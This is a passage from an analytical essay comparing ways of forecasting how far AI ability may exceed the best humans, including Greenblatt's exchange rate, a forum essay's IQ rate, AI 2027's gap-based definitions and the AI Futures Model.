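The comparison is also mismatched because the 50 points describe one question, while a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, which widens its curve. If the models' curve for a single question spanned only half an order of magnitude, the rate would double to 100 points per order of magnitude.

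The essay's forecast is fairly modest despite its high rate. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude, which is probably more than better chips, better algorithms and more electricity can supply for a long time. It predicts an IQ of roughly 300 to 500 by the early 2030s, and less in subjects where good training data are hard to make.

### One example through both

| | Greenblatt's rate | The forum essay's rate |
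|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude | 1.2 SDs, or 18 points | 50 points, or 3.3 SDs |
| Six orders of magnitude | 7.2 SDs, or 108 points | 300 points, or 20 SDs |
| Increase needed to go from IQ 55 to 145 | 5 orders of magnitude | 1.8 orders of magnitude |

Over six orders of magnitude, a system that started at an IQ of 140 would reach 248 at Greenblatt's rate and 440 at the essay's. The essay's full range of 25 to 100 points per order of magnitude would add 150 to 600 points.

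These figures aren't strictly comparable. Greenblatt measures spread within a profession, where people have already passed exams and interviews, so one of his SDs needn't equal 15 IQ points. He admits he estimated that spread partly from exams that a much broader group takes. He also assumes some of each tenfold increase goes to more copies and higher speed. Still, even at his upper figure of 1.4 SDs per tenfold increase, six orders of magnitude would add only 126 points. He is also describing progress after AI has automated AI research, while the essay extends the trend of the past five years.

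Most of the threefold gap comes instead from the essay's assumption that a benchmark curve and an IQ question's curve span equal amounts of ability. Greenblatt didn't need this assumption for the exams, because he compared two models' positions among the same human test-takers.

In his exam results, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about 1.2 SDs, but the essay's rate of 50 points per order of magnitude implies a lead of 3.3 to 5 SDs. The essay also cites IQ test scores from Tracking AI, on questions that models had probably not seen. These scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that is also 15 to 20 points per order of magnitude, close to Greenblatt's 18.

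The essay treats the IQ results as a lower bound, because models cross the human range at different times for different skills, which slows the rise of a total score. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the 50 points describe progress on one narrow skill at a time, so a forecast of what a system can do overall should use the lower rate.

### Human gaps in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which an AI company automates its own research and builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that 2027 was close to the team's single most likely year, and that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date had already moved later before publication.

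*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines superintelligence using the gap between the median and the best human professional as a unit. It calls a system a superhuman AI researcher if it can do the job of the best human researcher 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. A *superintelligent* AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead at every cognitive task, with the gap measured between the median and best professionals in each whole field.

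To estimate the gap, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median. The median answer was 6.25 times. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, accounted for a factor of 3.25. Two gaps in taste multiply to 3.25², or about ten. They had estimated that algorithms would improve 25 times as fast with superhuman researchers as with people alone, so with superintelligent researchers they would improve 250 times as fast.

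The gap also sets the schedule. Suppose it takes 10 years of human research to build an automated median researcher and 5 more to match the best. The total has grown by a factor of 1.5. If each gap needs the same proportional increase, two further gaps need

15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

of human research. With AI doing the work between 25 and 250 times as fast, their simulation reduces this to about four months.

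If crossing the first gap took 10 years instead of 5, the total would double with each gap, and the same calculation would give 20 × 2² − 20, or 60 years. The 80 per cent range for the 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years. The starting point is also uncertain. *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that the first AI to outdo the best human programmers will have research taste at the 25th percentile of researchers, while AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* puts it at the median or higher.

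Eight friends are a small sample, and they were guessing about companies that don't exist. If the true ratio for taste were 2 rather than 3.25, two gaps would give a factor of 4 instead of 10, and the error would grow with every further gap.

### What the later model changed

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the team's earlier forecast, keeps the definitions based on two gaps but relies less on guesses about how long each gap takes to cross. Its adjustable parameters include the ratio between the best and median researchers, how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and how much harder new ideas become to find. The team estimated the rate of improvement in research taste from how quickly AI had crossed the human range on various past measures.

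These numbers determine whether AI research would speed itself up through better taste alone. In the earlier model, progress accelerated sharply, with each doubling of research speed taking about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model with Lifland's estimates, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before in the median case, though doublings still get faster in 38 per cent of simulations. The team attributes most of the change to its new estimate of how quickly AI gains taste, which draws on evidence about the human range.

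With Lifland's median settings, one version of the old model predicted a superhuman programmer in January 2027, and the new model predicts one in December 2031. The date moved mainly because the new model includes less help from AI before that point. Lifland's own median had been 2030 because he had added time for anything the old model might have missed. Three months after publishing the new model, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again.

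The model still needs an estimate of how much ability far above the human range is worth. A critic worked through an example in which the best researcher is three SDs above the median and has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Someone nine SDs above the median would then have 3.7³, or about 50, times the median researcher's taste. The critic had no idea whether that was right. The team replied that the model includes a limit on taste, so the growth eventually slows, and that a survey of 12 people roughly supported the pattern within the human range.

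### Can the units bear the weight?

No one has observed a person 11 SDs above the median, so there are no measurements of what such a person could do. IQ scores don't fill this gap, because they are ranks converted into points. Greenblatt therefore assumes that some underlying quantity produces the normal curve among people, and that extra computation keeps increasing it beyond the limits of human biology.

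An online discussion, *It's not even clear what it would mean to be a 300-IQ human*, suggests giving such numbers a meaning through tests with natural units, such as reaction time or the number of digits a person can repeat. Suppose adults average 7 digits with an SD of 1.2, and digit span correlates with general intelligence at 0.5. Someone 7.2 SDs above average in intelligence would be expected to repeat

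7 + 0.5 × 7.2 × 1.2 ≈ 11 digits.

That is a definite prediction about a person. It doesn't work for a language model, which can repeat thousands of digits without being a genius. It can fail for people too. Lewis's *General capability* mentions memory athletes who have trained themselves to repeat hundreds of digits.

Lewis also criticises the curves behind the 50-point estimate. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses the same kind of curve to convert benchmark scores into ability. A model that scores 88 per cent on a benchmark comes out three units above one that scores 27 per cent, but only because the researchers chose a logistic curve. Other curves fit the data about as well and give different distances. The choice matters little for existing models, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of them, but it matters more when a forecaster extends the scale far past the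 best model.

A model's skills also improve at different rates. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.5 SDs on the SAT to 1.9 in calculus. If that lead took one order of magnitude, and both rates continued for six orders of magnitude, the model would gain 3 SDs on the SAT and more than 11 in calculus. Greenblatt expects similar unevenness. He thinks that by the time systems match the best experts at a whole job, they will be radically superhuman at parts of it.

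Test designers can add to the distortion. Lewis notes that many new reasoning tests appeared in 2024, just as developers began releasing models trained to reason. These tests separated strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests did. The new tests may therefore account for part of the acceleration researchers found that year.

### What each tenfold increase buys

Both exchange rates assume that ability grows with the logarithm of computation, so each step costs ten times as much as the last. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) shows how steep this is. In OpenAI's 2020 results, a model's prediction error was proportional to

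(computation)^(−0.05).

Halving the error therefore took about a million times as much computation. Greenblatt's six orders of magnitude are also a millionfold increase. That growth would add 7.2 SDs at his rate, or 20 at the forum essay's, and by this law it would halve prediction error.

A small fall in error can make a system much more useful, and *The Scaling Paradox* accepts that economic returns may grow much faster than technical scores. But we can't work out from the scaling law how many human SDs a halving of error corresponds to.

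The rate also depends on the kind of training. OpenAI's chart for o1 shows accuracy on a mathematics contest rising from about 33 to 66 per cent as the company increased reinforcement learning a hundredfold. On a logistic curve, going from 10 to 90 per cent at that rate would take more than a millionfold increase. The forum essay assumes a tenfold increase, but its figure includes every kind of improvement, so the two figures don't contradict each other. A forecaster still has to know which kind of growth will continue.

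Even the yearly growth in effective compute is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model will fall by a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200. If hardware and spending multiply this by the factor of 3.75 that Genewein and colleagues use, effective compute would grow between 7.5-fold and 750-fold. At Greenblatt's rate, that is a gain of between one and three and a half SDs a year.

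### Whether the returns stop near the best humans

A system could be six standard deviations better than any person at some task and gain little from it. Greenblatt suggests looking at the top of the human range for a hint about whether this would happen. The best researchers at AI companies seem far more productive than the median ones, so returns to ability aren't flattening there. He adds that returns might still fall steeply just beyond the best human, and that his forecast extrapolates across a range wider than all human variation.

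Kokotajlo and Lifland are more confident that research taste can go beyond that of today's best researchers. They think it would be a coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the best person yet measured. They guess that the limit for humans might be about as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their colleagues, by a loose analogy with the rule that things that have lasted a long time tend to last much longer. Among the people of a thousand or a million Earths, someone might have ten times the taste of today's best. They call this highly speculative.

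The coincidence argument is good evidence that the limit isn't *exactly* at the top of the human range. It doesn't show whether the limit is 10 per cent higher or a thousand times higher, and the answer probably differs between tasks. Better judgment doesn't help anyone predict a coin toss, but it can help someone choose experiments for as long as better ones remain to be found.

There is also a reason returns might rise. A brilliant scientist competes with others who are nearly as good and would soon have made many of the same discoveries. A system far ahead of everyone else would have the easiest remaining discoveries to itself.

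### Extrapolating measured progress

Greenblatt offers an alternative that doesn't require converting computation into ability. A forecaster would measure how long AI took to get from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers. If that took two years, and automated research then produced five years of ordinary progress in one year, AI would cross 2.5 more gaps of the same size. In a field of two million, he puts the median employee at 1.5 SDs and the best few at 4.5. Each gap is therefore three SDs, so AI would advance by another 7.5 SDs in that year.

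This is very close to the 7.2 SDs from his main method, but it doesn't independently confirm that result. Both methods start from the same forecast of growth, because he takes five years of progress to be about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. The two years are an illustrative assumption, and four years would have given 3.75 SDs.

The forecaster also has to account for AI speeding up research while it crosses the gap. In another of Greenblatt's examples, the crossing takes one calendar year, but progress that year is three times as fast as normal. The gap therefore equals three years of progress at the normal rate, and five more years' worth would cross only 1.7 more gaps of that size.

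This method is better because it uses the speed of actual AI systems in the field itself. It would also work with measures that don't involve people, such as how much a researcher improves an algorithm with a fixed amount of computing. But nobody can apply it fully until AI reaches the level of the best researchers, and by then the forecast would cover only the next year or so.

### Forecasts without a human scale

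Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes how Tom Davidson estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs to being able to do all of them. The small difference in brain size between less and more intelligent people suggested an increase of less than one order of magnitude. But AI could already write better essays than many people while being unable to do most of their jobs, so the comparison looked unreliable. Davidson instead settled on a range of one to nine orders of magnitude, centred on about four.

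Others extrapolate measurable quantities. Genewein and colleagues say that effective compute would grow 1,000-fold by the end of the decade if the trend continues. One of the exchange rates above converts that growth to 3.6 SDs and the other to 150 IQ points, so a forecast on a human scale depends heavily on the conversion.

The AI Futures Project also describes a forecast based on revenue. In late 2025, the leading AI companies had annual revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Revenue has a true zero and a unit that means the same thing every year. But no industry has kept growing at that rate, and revenue depends on prices and competition as well as on what models can do.

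A major advantage of countable forecasts is that people can check and correct them. Davidson's estimate was part of a model that originally predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that with newer figures the model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Even a countable forecast can be hard to score fairly. Suppose a forecaster predicts that models will reach 32 per cent on a benchmark by the end of the year, and they reach 94. The forecast is 62 points too low, but the forecaster may have been wrong about the timing by less than a year. Models have typically taken about a year to go from 10 to 90 per cent, and on a logistic curve the step from 32 to 94 is shorter than that.

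Nobody can yet score a prediction that a system will be six standard deviations above the best human. Forecasters would first have to specify the profession, the tasks, the people to compare the system with, and the result that would prove them wrong.
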